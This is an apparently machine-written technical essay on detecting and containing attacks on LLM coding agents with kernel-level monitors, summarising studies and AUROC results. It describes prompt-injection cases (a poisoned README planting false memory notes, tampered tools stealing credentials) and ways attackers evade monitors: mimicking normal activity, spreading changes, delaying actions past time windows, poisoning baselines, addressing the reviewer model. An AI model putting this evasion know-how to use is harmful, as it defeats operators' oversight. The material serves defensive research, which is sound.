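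Checking a random sample of the quiet runs is sensible, but it can't prove that the rest are free of attacks. If a reviewer examines 300 and finds no attack, then under the 3/n bound, up to 1 percent of the quiet runs could still contain one, or about 100 in 10,000. Ruling out a share above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 reviews.

It is safer to build the new baseline from runs of the fixed scenarios used before a release, and the operator can add live runs after reviewing them. The operator should keep the old baseline for a while and score the same recent runs with both. Any run that only the old baseline flags deserves attention, because retraining has made it look normal. The operator can also replay recordings of known attacks against the new baseline. If it misses an attack that the old one caught, the operator should investigate before switching.

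## When an attack looks like ordinary work

Raising a threshold or retraining a baseline helps only if attacks and clean runs give the detector different inputs. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to remember that the tests need a network connection, and the agent adds a 60-byte note to its memory file. In another run, a poisoned README leads the agent to add a 60-byte note saying that the tests are unreliable and can be skipped. In both runs, the same program writes the same number of bytes to the same file, so the runs differ only in the text of the note.

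### The overlap argument

Chen and colleagues build a general argument on cases like this. It has four premises:

1. The attacker acts through the agent, so the malicious operation comes from the agent's own account.
2. The agent's legitimate work includes updating the same file, so a policy can't simply forbid the operation.
3. The detector's score depends only on its observation model, which here means the account, the file, the kind of operation and metadata such as size and timing.
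4. At least one malicious operation matches a legitimate update in all of these respects.

The detector therefore gives both operations the same score, so at any threshold it flags both or neither. If it raises some alarms at random, it is equally likely to flag either one.

The argument's logic is hard to fault, but it applies only to a detector that judges each operation from the details of that operation alone. A detector that also receives earlier events might tell the two notes apart, since the agent read a poisoned README before writing one of them. This would help only if the agent read no README in the harmless run, and coding agents usually read one. Chen and colleagues accept that later behavior can add information and that a component running on the same machine could inspect a file's contents.

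The argument also doesn't establish how often overlap occurs. One matching pair is enough for the conclusion, and a detector that fails on that pair could still catch 99 percent of attacks. Chen and colleagues don't claim that every attack on self-state overlaps with a legitimate update. To measure how much overlap weakens a detector, we need to compare how often each observation occurs in attacks and in clean runs.

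### A limit on the error rates

Let A(x) be the share of attack runs that give the detector observation x, and C(x) the share of clean runs that do. The total variation distance between attacks and clean runs is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ Σₓ |A(x) − C(x)|.

It is 0 if every observation is equally common in both groups and 1 if no observation occurs in both. For any detector,

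true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

Flagging observation x adds A(x) to the detector's true-positive rate and C(x) to its false-positive rate, so the gap between the rates changes by A(x) − C(x). The gap is therefore widest when the detector flags exactly those observations that are more common in attacks than in ordinary work, and it then equals the sum of the positive differences. Because the shares in each group add up to 1, the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size, so the widest gap is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is TV.

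The same limit applies to any attempt to tell two groups apart. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) discusses it for software that tries to recognize AI-written text, and points out that earlier work assumed a single, known distribution for each group. The designer of such software can generate as much AI text as necessary, but an operator who monitors agents can collect clean runs and not future attacks. The limit still holds, but the operator doesn't know which observations to flag to reach it. An anomaly detector flags the ones that are rare in clean runs, which works only if they are more common in attacks.

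### An example with three sizes of write

Suppose each run contains one write, and the detector receives only its size, recorded as small, medium or large. Clean runs and attacks are each split evenly between coding and operations. These numbers are invented.

| Runs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean coding | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Clean operations | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| All clean runs | 70% | 20% | 10% |
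| Attacks, in either workload | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Across all runs, the differences between attacks and clean runs are −20, 0 and +20 points. Their absolute values add up to 40 points, and the limit is half of that, or 0.20. The next table gives the limit for each case and a rule that reaches it.

| Runs and information | Writes to flag | Attacks flagged | Clean runs flagged | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
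| All runs, workload unknown | large | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Coding runs only | medium and large | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Operations runs only | large | 30% | 20% | 0.10 |
| All runs, workload known | medium and large in coding, large in operations | 40% | 15% | 0.25 |

Giving the detector the workload label raises the limit from 0.20 to 0.25, the average of the limits for coding and operations. The gain comes from medium writes. Across all runs, they are as common in attacks as in clean runs, so flagging them does not help. In coding, they are twice as common in attacks as in clean runs, so a detector with the label can flag them there and ignore them in operations.

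A correct label can't lower the limit, because a detector can ignore the label and apply the same rule as before. *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014), a paper on secret communication, lists the more general property that adding a variable to each observation can't reduce the total variation distance. By the same reasoning, removing detail can't increase it. For instance, replacing exact addresses with "internal" and "external" makes the baseline easier to learn but may lower the limit.

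The 0.10 in the table does not contradict this, because it and the 0.20 use different clean runs. If attacks occur only during operations work, 0.10 is the limit among operations runs, while 0.20 is the limit for all runs without a label. The rule "flag large writes" has a false-positive rate of 10 percent overall only because half of the clean runs are coding runs, which contain no large writes. Among operations runs, it flags 20 percent of clean runs whether or not the detector receives a label.

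If we instead count false alarms over all clean runs, the limit with the label is 0.50 when attacks occur only in operations. A detector reaches this limit by flagging every operations run, which catches all the attacks but also flags half of all clean runs. This rule relies only on attacks happening during operations work, and doesn't distinguish operations runs that contain an attack from those that don't.

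### Why a higher limit may not help

The rule with the largest gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate isn't always the best one to use. In coding runs, flagging only large writes lowers the detection rate from 50 to 30 percent and the false-positive rate from 10 percent to zero. This shrinks the gap from 40 points to 30, but when attacks are rare, most operators would prefer the rule with no false alarms.

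The detector has no such choice in the operations runs. Large writes are only 1.5 times as common in attacks as in clean runs, and no other size distinguishes the two better. To keep false alarms to 0.2 percent, the rate allowed in the earlier example, the detector could flag only one large write in 100, and it would catch 0.3 percent of attacks. The general limit on the true-positive rate is much higher. As *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains in a different setting, it is the false-positive rate plus the total variation distance, which here gives 10.2 percent. The limit can therefore be used to rule out a good detector, but not to show that one exists at a tolerable false-positive rate.

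A real detector also has to estimate the frequencies from data. Suppose it flags any size that never appeared in the clean training runs, and it has only five operations runs to learn from. The chance that these include a large write but no medium one is

0.7⁵ − 0.5⁵ ≈ 14%.

The detector would then flag medium writes, which occur in 30 percent of clean operations runs but only 20 percent of attacks, so it would do worse than random alarms. Chen and colleagues also warn that dividing the clean data by workload may fragment it and increase false alarms, although the separate baselines raised slightly fewer in their test on 60 clean runs.

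Wrong labels can also cancel the benefit. If every attack in the example were labeled "operations", the rules for known workloads would catch 30 percent of attacks instead of 40 percent and still flag 15 percent of clean runs. The gap between those two rates would be 15 points, smaller than the 20-point gap without any label.

### Evidence from matched runs

Chen and colleagues looked for overlap directly in 21 matched pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in the malicious content, which led the agent in every attack run to make a lasting change to its self-state. The team checked whether the provenance graph identified the changed file, whether it traced the change to the agent, and whether it linked the change to a file the agent had read earlier.

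| What the provenance graph contained | Attack runs | Matched clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| The file that changed | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| A link from the change to the agent's processes | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| A chain from an outside file to the change, where one was possible | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In the other eight pairs, the content arrived in a user's message or over the network, so the graph had no file to link to the change. An alarm for every chain from an outside file to self-state would have caught 12 of the 13 attacks it could apply to, but it would also have flagged all 13 matching clean runs. The graph is still useful after an alarm because it shows an investigator which file and process were responsible.

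The comparison covers only these few properties, not the size or timing of the writes or the rest of the graph, so the paired runs may have differed in ways that another detector could use. The sample of 21 pairs is also small. If a property differed in 13 percent of all such pairs, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding no difference in a sample of this size.

### Similar medians and different tails

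King and colleagues compared a much larger set of runs but didn't match them one to one. They counted seven kinds of activity in 1,225 benign sessions and 1,358 sessions with a successful attack. Each cell below gives the benign figure, then the attack figure.

| Count per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execve` calls | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| `clone` calls | 30 / 30 | 56 / 91 | 420 / 23,493 |
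| `connect` calls | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| `sendto` calls | 24 / 28 | 75 / 74 | 241 / 251 |
| Distinct external addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |
| Distinct paths in `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |
| `openat` calls | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |

The medians are nearly identical, and the large differences appear only among the most active sessions. In 109 of the attacks, about 8 percent, the agent exhausts resources by repeating commands or downloads many times. These attacks probably account for much of the extreme activity, though King and colleagues don't break the percentiles down by type of attack.

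A threshold on one of these counts would therefore catch few attacks. Suppose a detector flags sessions with more than 7,652 `openat` calls, which about 1 percent of benign sessions exceed. It would catch fewer than 10 percent of attack sessions, since 90 percent of them made no more than 2,482 calls. Counting `sendto` calls would be even less useful, because the benign and attack counts are close at all three points.

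However, similar counts don't prove that the runs as a whole are similar. Suppose half of the clean runs read few files and send little data, while the other half read many files and send a lot. Half of the attacks read few files but send a lot, and the rest read many files but send little. Each measurement alone would have the same distribution in attacks and clean runs, but the two together would separate them perfectly.

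Combinations do seem to help with the real sessions. King and colleagues gave XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, 57 measurements from the system-call record. It reached an area under the curve of 0.75 on families of attack that were absent from its training data. We can convert this into a rough estimate of the total variation distance. If the distance is d, the true-positive rate can't exceed the false-positive rate plus d, so the area is at most

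½ + d − d²/2.

An area of 0.75 requires d to be at least 0.29. This bound is approximate because 0.75 is an average over seven tests, but it rules out near-complete overlap in this collection.

The test by Chen and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for attacks that write to self-state. Apart from sampling error, the gap between any detector's two rates is a lower bound on the distance. The per-workload write score had a gap of 75 points on the runs it could decide. STIDE's gap of 3 points may only reflect a poor rule, "flag any unseen sequence", and doesn't show that attacks and clean runs made nearly the same calls.

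The amount of overlap also depends on the attack. King and colleagues tested ten detectors that received only kernel evidence and found an average area under the curve of 0.98 for silent theft through log files, but 0.70 for attacks that plant a misleading reference in material the agent retrieves. A planted reference affects only text, so it hardly changes the agent's system calls.

### Attackers who adapt

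All of these measurements come from fixed collections of attacks. An attacker who expects a detector may make a malicious run resemble normal behavior. The attacker can also spread changes over time, which can keep the activity in any one period below the alarm threshold, or contaminate the training data so that the baseline includes the attack as normal behavior.

Forrest and colleagues discuss all three problems in their 2008 review of system-call monitoring. They argue that imitation is difficult because the attacker must know precisely what is normal on a particular machine. When the same programs ran on three computers with the same version of the operating system, their lookahead pairs differed by an average of 22 to 25 percent. They acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much protection this variation gives in practice. The protection is probably weaker for agents,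 because a misled agent carries out the attack with the programs it already uses for ordinary work, and uses them in much the same way.

The leniency that gives lookahead pairs fewer false alarms also makes them more vulnerable to imitation, as Inoue and Somayaji acknowledge. A separate baseline for each workload can make imitation harder. In the example with three sizes of write, an attacker who matched the overall mix of 70, 20 and 10 percent would lower the limit to zero for a detector without workload labels. Among coding runs the limit would still be 0.20, because medium and large writes would be more common than in clean coding runs. An attack that needs a large write can't blend into coding runs, because clean ones never contain a large write.

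Little evidence exists on gradual attacks against agents. Chen and colleagues' classification includes attacks spread over many small changes, but they tested only single attacks within otherwise normal sessions. King and colleagues judge each session separately and exclude anything that develops across sessions. A monitor that scores runs one at a time could miss a change that becomes suspicious only over a week, so an operator should also compare the agent's self-state over longer periods.

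The main protection against contamination is still to collect and review clean runs carefully. Forrest and colleagues point out that a baseline derived from a program's code has no learning period for an attacker to exploit. Such a baseline wouldn't work well for an agent, because the agent's code permits almost any command and the language model chooses which ones to run.

### Attacks that don't overlap

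Some attacks require an operation that the agent never legitimately performs. Chen and colleagues call these cross-boundary attacks. Their examples are contacting a forbidden network address and modifying a protected process on the host. If no clean run contacts the address, a rule that flags the connection catches every such attack without false alarms, so the rarity of attacks no longer matters. Access control can usually refuse such a connection before any data leaves.

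This works only if the operator can draw the boundary correctly. An agent that summarises local documents may need to reach only its model provider's address, so a short list of permitted addresses is enough. An agent that installs packages may need a list that includes a public file-storage site, and data theft through that site would again look like ordinary traffic.

Whether an attack resembles ordinary work depends on the deployment. Suppose one operator forbids a coding agent to change its main memory file during normal tasks, while another runs a research agent whose job includes keeping notes there. A malicious note in that file would clearly break the first operator's rule, but it would resemble the research agent's routine work. Similarly, if an agent never has a reason to change the permissions on its memory file, an operator can block such changes or raise an alarm for each one.

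An operator can't draw such a boundary between the two 60-byte notes, because the agent has permission to write both. Telling them apart requires information the detector didn't receive, such as the text of the notes or the user's request.

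## Adding context that system calls lack

The user's request would distinguish the two 60-byte notes, because the user asked for only one, while the other followed an instruction in a README file. An agent's own records usually contain the request, the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls. King and colleagues collected both these records and the system calls for 4,047 sessions, so they could measure what each kind of evidence contributes.

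### Two records of the same session

For each session, the team kept the system-call log, the agent's transcript and a list of the available tools. Many of the tools came from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. These servers send the agent a manifest with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in a tool's description.

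The sessions cover 17 threat models, each combining a way in with a goal, such as a poisoned file that leads to credential theft. Three of the 17 produced no successful attacks because the agent refused to cooperate. The team grouped the other 14 into 12 kinds of attack by what a monitor could observe, and then into seven families.

Software reduced each session to 86 numerical features, 57 from the kernel and 29 from the application. The kernel features include how often each call occurred, ratios such as writes to reads, and the number of distinct addresses and paths. The application features include the length of the prompt, the number of failed tool calls, and how often instructions appear in the tool descriptions. No feature records a particular file name or address, so an attacker can't evade them by renaming a file.

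The team compared ten detectors. AdaBoost and XGBoost each combine many decision trees. TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks that other researchers had already trained on tables of data, and they take the labelled sessions as examples. Three large Qwen3 language models received 14 labelled examples and descriptions of common attacks, but no further training. The team fine-tuned three smaller language models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, on labelled sessions. All the language models read text instead of the 86 numbers. The kernel part of that text was a short summary of the system-call log.

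### What an AUROC measures

King and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which earlier sections called the area under the curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Suppose a detector scores three attacks 9, 6 and 3, and four clean sessions 7, 4, 2 and 1. A threshold of 8 catches one attack and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 5 catches two attacks and flags one clean session, and a threshold of 3 catches all three attacks and flags two clean sessions. The area under the curve equals the share of attack–clean pairs in which the attack scores higher. Here that is 9 of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

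AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are or on the choice of threshold. But it averages over all false-positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. The next table shows what three AUROCs would mean in practice if the scores of attacks and clean sessions were normally distributed with the same spread.

| AUROC | Attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate | Attacks caught at a 0.2% false-positive rate |
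|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 3% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 8% |
| 0.922 | 77% | 19% |

The 0.2 percent column uses the alarm budget from the earlier example. Real scores won't follow normal curves exactly. Some attacks in this collection made far more calls than any ordinary session, so a detector might catch more of them at a low false-positive rate than the table indicates. Still, a detector with a respectable AUROC can miss most attacks when its threshold is set to keep the number of alarms tolerable.

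### Results on unfamiliar attacks

In one test, King and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of attack. In a harder test, they removed one family of attacks from training, tested on that family, and repeated this for all seven families. They also held back the harmless sessions that used the same tool servers. The table gives the average AUROC from the harder test.

| Detector | Application data | Kernel data | Both |
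|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
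| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

Every detector did better with kernel data than with application data, and adding kernel data to application data always helped. Adding application data to kernel data clearly helped AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and Qwen3-80B, but clearly hurt Llama. For the other five detectors, the uncertainty was too large to tell whether it helped or hurt.

Llama's drop from 0.922 to 0.791 is the most surprising result, because application data slightly improved its score, from 0.977 to 0.984, when training and test attacks came from the same families. The model may have learned the wording of the attacks it trained on, which would not help it detect a new family. XGBoost shows a similar pattern. With application data alone, its AUROC fell from 0.922 on familiar attacks to 0.703 on unfamiliar ones.

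Llama's 0.922 with kernel data needs some caution too. Its input summary lists network addresses and temporary file names in full, and the laboratory's attacks sent stolen data to a few reserved test addresses. A fine-tuned model could learn to recognize these. The team's separate test of Llama on summaries without such identifiers is a useful comparison for anyone relying on the 0.922. XGBoost's 0.750 doesn't have this problem, because XGBoost received only counts and ratios.

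The labels could also have favoured kernel data. A session counts as an attack only if a prewritten check finds the attack's effect in the record, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that check looks only at system calls. King and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 239 attack sessions whose main effect appeared in the application data, in some cases alongside a kernel effect. The advantage of kernel data grew from 0.16–0.23 to 0.37–0.42 for the three fine-tuned models, so the labels are unlikely to explain it, at least for these models.

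More context helped the Qwen3 models only when they were also given attack descriptions and examples. Without either, they scored between 0.57 and 0.59 on application data, and adding the kernel summary lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is close to guessing. With descriptions and 14 examples, the same combination gave the 0.72 to 0.83 in the table. In a test with descriptions but no examples, a full list of events in order did worse than the short kernel summary, averaging 0.583 compared with 0.669.

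### Which attacks each record reveals

The averages hide large differences between attacks. The next table shows the mean AUROC across all ten detectors for five of the 12 kinds of attack. These figures come from the easier test, in which the detectors had trained on other examples of the same attack.

| Kind of attack | Attack sessions | Application data | Kernel data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
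| Silent theft through log files | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning of audit logs | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Misleading reference in retrieved material | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In a silent theft, a tampered tool returns the expected answer but also reads a credentials file and writes its contents to a log. The transcript looks normal, and the extra reads and writes appear only in the system calls.

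With a misleading reference, the attacker plants a false citation or link in material that the agent retrieves, and the agent repeats it. Most of the evidence is therefore in the text rather than in the system calls.

Combining the records helps most with attacks that leave a weak trace in each. The clearest example is attempts to manipulate the agent's preferences, where each record alone scored below 0.75 but the two together scored 0.834. The size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 29 such sessions.

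### What a clean baseline would add to this

All ten detectors learned from labelled attacks or received labelled examples. Holding out one attack family still leaves six others to learn from, so the results don't show how well a baseline built only from clean runs could detect attacks.

King and colleagues tested one such detector, the LSTM mentioned earlier, which was trained only on harmless sessions. Its average AUROC on the held-out families was 0.517, barely better than guessing.

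This result is discouraging for detectors that rely on the order of calls, but it is weak evidence about clean baselines in general. Three other networks trained on the raw events with labelled attacks still reached only 0.553 to 0.578, while a detector trained with labels on the short summary reached 0.836. The raw event stream therefore seems to account for much of the LSTM's failure. The study did not fit a clean baseline to the counts and ratios that worked well for XGBoost, either for all sessions together or for each workload, so how well one would work is unknown.

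### The same detectors on another agent

A detector can also depend on context that its designer never meant to include. All the original sessions used Claude Code. To check whether the results depended on it, King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different language model, Devstral 2, in a small Python program of their own. Detectors trained on the Claude Code sessions then scored the new ones. The test covered five attack families, and this time the detectors had trained on all five.

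| Detector | Data | AUROC on the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | both | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | kernel | 0.849 |
| XGBoost | both | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | both | 0.662 |

The team traced TabPFN's poor result to one feature, the number of distinct paths in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. Claude Code always writes some files there for its own use, so the count was above zero in every training session. The Python program kept its tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57 percent of its sessions. TabPFN had learned a link between this count and attacks, but the link held only for Claude Code.

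XGBoost received the same feature and still scored 0.842, so a misleading feature doesn't affect every detector equally. TabPFN's figure is also imprecise, with an average standard error of 0.17 per family. Qwen3-80B may have scored nearly perfectly because the new sessions were easier. On the original sessions, it scored about 0.84 even with examples from every family.

A clean baseline could fail in the same way. If clean Claude Code runs always touch between 1 and 10 temporary paths, a harmless run of the Python program that touches none would look anomalous. This is another reason to include the agent's software in the workload label. It also helps to ask what causes each feature before deciding to keep it. A count that mainly reflects how the agent stores its working files is a poor choice, even if it separates attacks from clean runs well in one collection.

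### Joining model traffic to system calls

After each session, King and colleagues combined the two records by adding up what each contained. They didn't determine which tool call caused which system calls. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2025, tries to make that link while the agent is running.

AgentSight captures the agent's conversation with its model without changing the agent's code. Programs normally pass readable text to a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts it for the network. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the library's send and receive functions, and copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. Other probes in the kernel record new processes, opened files and network connections.

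It then links each reply from the model to the actions that followed, using three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- **Arguments:** a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model tells the coding agent to run `pytest tests/test_parser.py`, and a shell below the agent starts `pytest` with that path 40 milliseconds later. All three clues (timing, matching text and process ancestry) link the command to the model's reply. But if the model tells the agent to run `build.py`, and that script contacts an unfamiliar address ten minutes later, only ancestry links the contact to the reply, because it falls outside the time window and the address never appeared in the reply. An attacker could arrange this by adding a delay to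 the script.

A second language model then reads the linked events and checks whether they fit the agent's task. In the README attack described earlier, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the transfer of `/etc/passwd` to an outside server as inconsistent with the task of building a C project. In another case, it detected that an agent was stuck repeating the same failed web search.

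These are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues report no true-positive or false-positive rate for AgentSight. In tests with three runs per task, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4 percent while reading a repository, 4.9 percent while writing code and 0.4 percent while compiling. The second model adds cost but doesn't delay the agent because it runs separately, so an attack may finish before the model returns its verdict.

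AgentSight records the agent's messages to its model, which a detector could use to distinguish the two 60-byte notes. The messages include the user's request, the contents of the README and the text of each note, so a reviewer could check which note the user had asked for. They also contain source code, customer data and sometimes passwords, so the operator has to protect the monitor's copy as carefully as the originals.

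### Letting the agent write rules for the kernel

Context can also help before an action takes place. Many software projects keep a file of instructions for agents to read. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns these instructions into rules that the kernel enforces. The team examined 2,116 statements in the files of 64 projects and found that 64 percent told the agent what to do or avoid. Of those instructions, 83 percent concerned something observable on the computer, such as a command or a file change.

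Nearly three quarters of the observable instructions were too vague to enforce as written. For example, "Run the tests before committing" means `go test` in one project and `npm test` in another. The agent has usually read enough of the project to identify the right command, so ActPlane has an agent write the rule. In a Go project, the rule can block `git commit` unless `go test` has passed since the last change to a Go file.

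Enforcing this rule requires a record of earlier events. ActPlane labels processes, files and network connections, and passes the labels along as data moves. A process that reads `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, acquires a label. A rule can then refuse any connection from a labelled process. Because these checks run in the kernel, they also apply when the agent hides a command in a script.

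The labels are never removed, which can make a rule too broad. If the agent's main process reads `.env` once, a rule that blocks all later connections would cut the agent off from its own model. The rule has to exempt the model provider, but then it can't stop the agent from sending the passwords in `.env` to that provider.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane increased the time to replay an agent's tool calls by 1.9 percent and the time to compile the Linux kernel by 6.5 percent. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 percent. No rule fired in these tests.

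In a test of how well agents followed project rules, ActPlane led to the right outcome in 86 of 114 attempted violations, compared with 38 to 44 for three systems that check prompts or tool calls. Most of the advantage came from violations inside scripts or other indirect steps. ActPlane handled 18 of 76 permitted sequences wrongly, mostly because an agent had translated the instruction into a rule that was too broad.

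The agent followed the rule far more often when ActPlane explained why it had stopped the agent. Without an explanation, the same kernel checks detected about as many violations, but only 27 of the 114 ended with the agent following the rule. An explanation helps an agent that has made a mistake, but it could also help a compromised agent find a way around the checks, which this test didn't measure.

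Zheng and colleagues also tried ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead to harmful actions. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent, but it also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. Before each task began, a separate agent wrote the rules from the task description. This favoured ActPlane, because the descriptions often named the file or command involved in the harm. An instruction hidden in a web page wouldn't appear in the task description, so these results don't show how well such rules would stop the agent from following it.

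### How far to trust what the agent supplies

A monitor that uses an agent's explanations has to allow for an attacker influencing them. In the poisoned README case, the agent might sincerely report that the extra command is part of the build. Copying the conversation outside the agent, as AgentSight does, prevents the agent from altering the copy, but the agent's statements in it could still be false.

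| Context | What the monitor can rely on | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, copied before the agent starts | the wording of the request | the user may be the attacker |
| Tool manifest | what the server offered when the monitor copied it | the server can lie about a tool or change the manifest later |
| Model traffic, copied outside the agent | what the agent and its model exchanged | the text may contain an attacker's instructions |
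| Log written by the agent | very little, if the agent can edit it | the agent can omit or invent entries |
| Rules that the agent adds during a run | the restrictions in those rules | the agent can leave out the restrictions that matter |

King and colleagues copied the tool manifest only once, at the start of each session, so their record would have missed any changes a server later made to its tool descriptions. AgentSight's second model, the reviewer, reads text that an attacker may have written, and that text could include instructions addressed to it. The reviewer therefore shouldn't be able to switch off the monitor or approve an action by itself.

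ActPlane deals with trust by separating the rules loaded before the agent starts from those the agent adds itself. A trusted process loads the first set, which stays in force throughout the run. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its descendant processes, but it can't remove or weaken the earlier rules. If an attacker controls the agent from the beginning, the agent may add no useful rules, but the original ones still apply. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim a safety guarantee only for rules loaded in advance. They treat the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is trying to comply.

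The same one-way principle would work for anomaly scores. Suppose a scheduler gives a run the workload label w and the agent declares the label v. The monitor can use the higher of the two scores:

max( s(x | w), s(x | v) ).

In the earlier example, a 300-byte write scored 28 against the coding baseline and 0.7 against the operations baseline. If an agent declared "operations" during a scheduled coding run, the write would still score 28, so the declaration can't prevent an alarm, although it can raise one.

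The drawback of this rule is that operators mostly want context so they can dismiss false alarms, and the rule doesn't let them use the agent's statements for that. They need evidence from outside the agent's control, such as the user's original request or a person's approval. Even the request may be too broad to help. For example, "Clean up the project and keep useful notes" could cover almost any change to the memory file.

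### Giving updates their own step

An operator can change how the agent is allowed to write instead of collecting more context about an ordinary write. In the access-control tests mentioned in the first section, Chen and colleagues tried six operations on the agent's memory file, `MEMORY.md`: overwriting it, appending to it, emptying it, renaming another file over it, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it.

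| Control | Blocked | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file that the agent owns | overwrite, append, empty | rename over, delete, restore permission and overwrite |
| Read-only file that the administrator owns | overwrite, append, empty, restore permission and overwrite | rename over, delete |
| Immutable file | all six | none |
| AppArmor | all six | none |
| Landlock | all six | none |

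The read-only settings failed because Linux treats deleting or renaming a file as a change to its directory. An agent that can write to the directory can therefore replace the file without writing to the old one. The other three controls also cover deleting and renaming. The kernel blocks changes to a file flagged as immutable until an administrator removes the flag. AppArmor lets an administrator specify which files a program may use, and Landlock lets a program restrict its own access and that of the processes it starts.

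All three also refused an update that the operator had approved, because they had no information to distinguish it from a malicious one. The same overlap between legitimate and malicious actions limits detectors.

Adding more history wouldn't necessarily help. An ActPlane rule could forbid an agent from changing memory after it reads an outside file, but in the matched pairs described earlier, clean runs had that pattern at least as often as attacks did.

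Chen and colleagues therefore suggest making updates to self-state a separate step with its own permission. They mention using a trusted program to make the changes, an explicit period for updates, or different permissions for different kinds of self-state. They haven't built or tested any of these.

With a trusted program, which they call an update broker, the process might work like this:

1. The operator removes the agent's permission to change `MEMORY.md`, using one of the controls that blocked all six operations.
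2. The agent sends the broker the text it wants to add and the reason for adding it.
3. The broker, which runs under another account, compares the proposal with the user's request and the current contents of the file.
4. It makes the change, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision where the agent can't edit it.

Any direct attempt by the agent to change the file is then a clear violation. The kernel can refuse it, and an alarm on such attempts needs no statistical baseline. The broker must still decide whether a particular note is malicious, but it has the note's text and the user's request when it does.

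An update period would be simpler to add, but it controls only when the agent can write. If the agent has already read the poisoned README, it can wait for the period to begin and then save the false note. The operator could reduce this risk by having a fresh process prepare the update from the user's request, without the documents that the agent read. The update would then also leave out legitimate lessons from those documents.

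Asking a person about every update would soon become impractical. The earlier example had 8,000 coding runs and 2,000 operations runs a day. At the averages Chen and colleagues measured, the coding runs would change about 1,200 files a day and the operations runs about 4,180, while the reviewer could check 20 alarms.

Separate permissions for each kind of self-state would reduce the number. The broker could add entries to a daily log automatically, check changes to long-term memory against the user's request, and refer changes in the agent's instructions to a person. An attacker would then target the log because its entries are added automatically, so the agent should treat the log as a record of events and never as instructions. A language model may not keep to that distinction reliably, so a false log entry could still influence later tasks.
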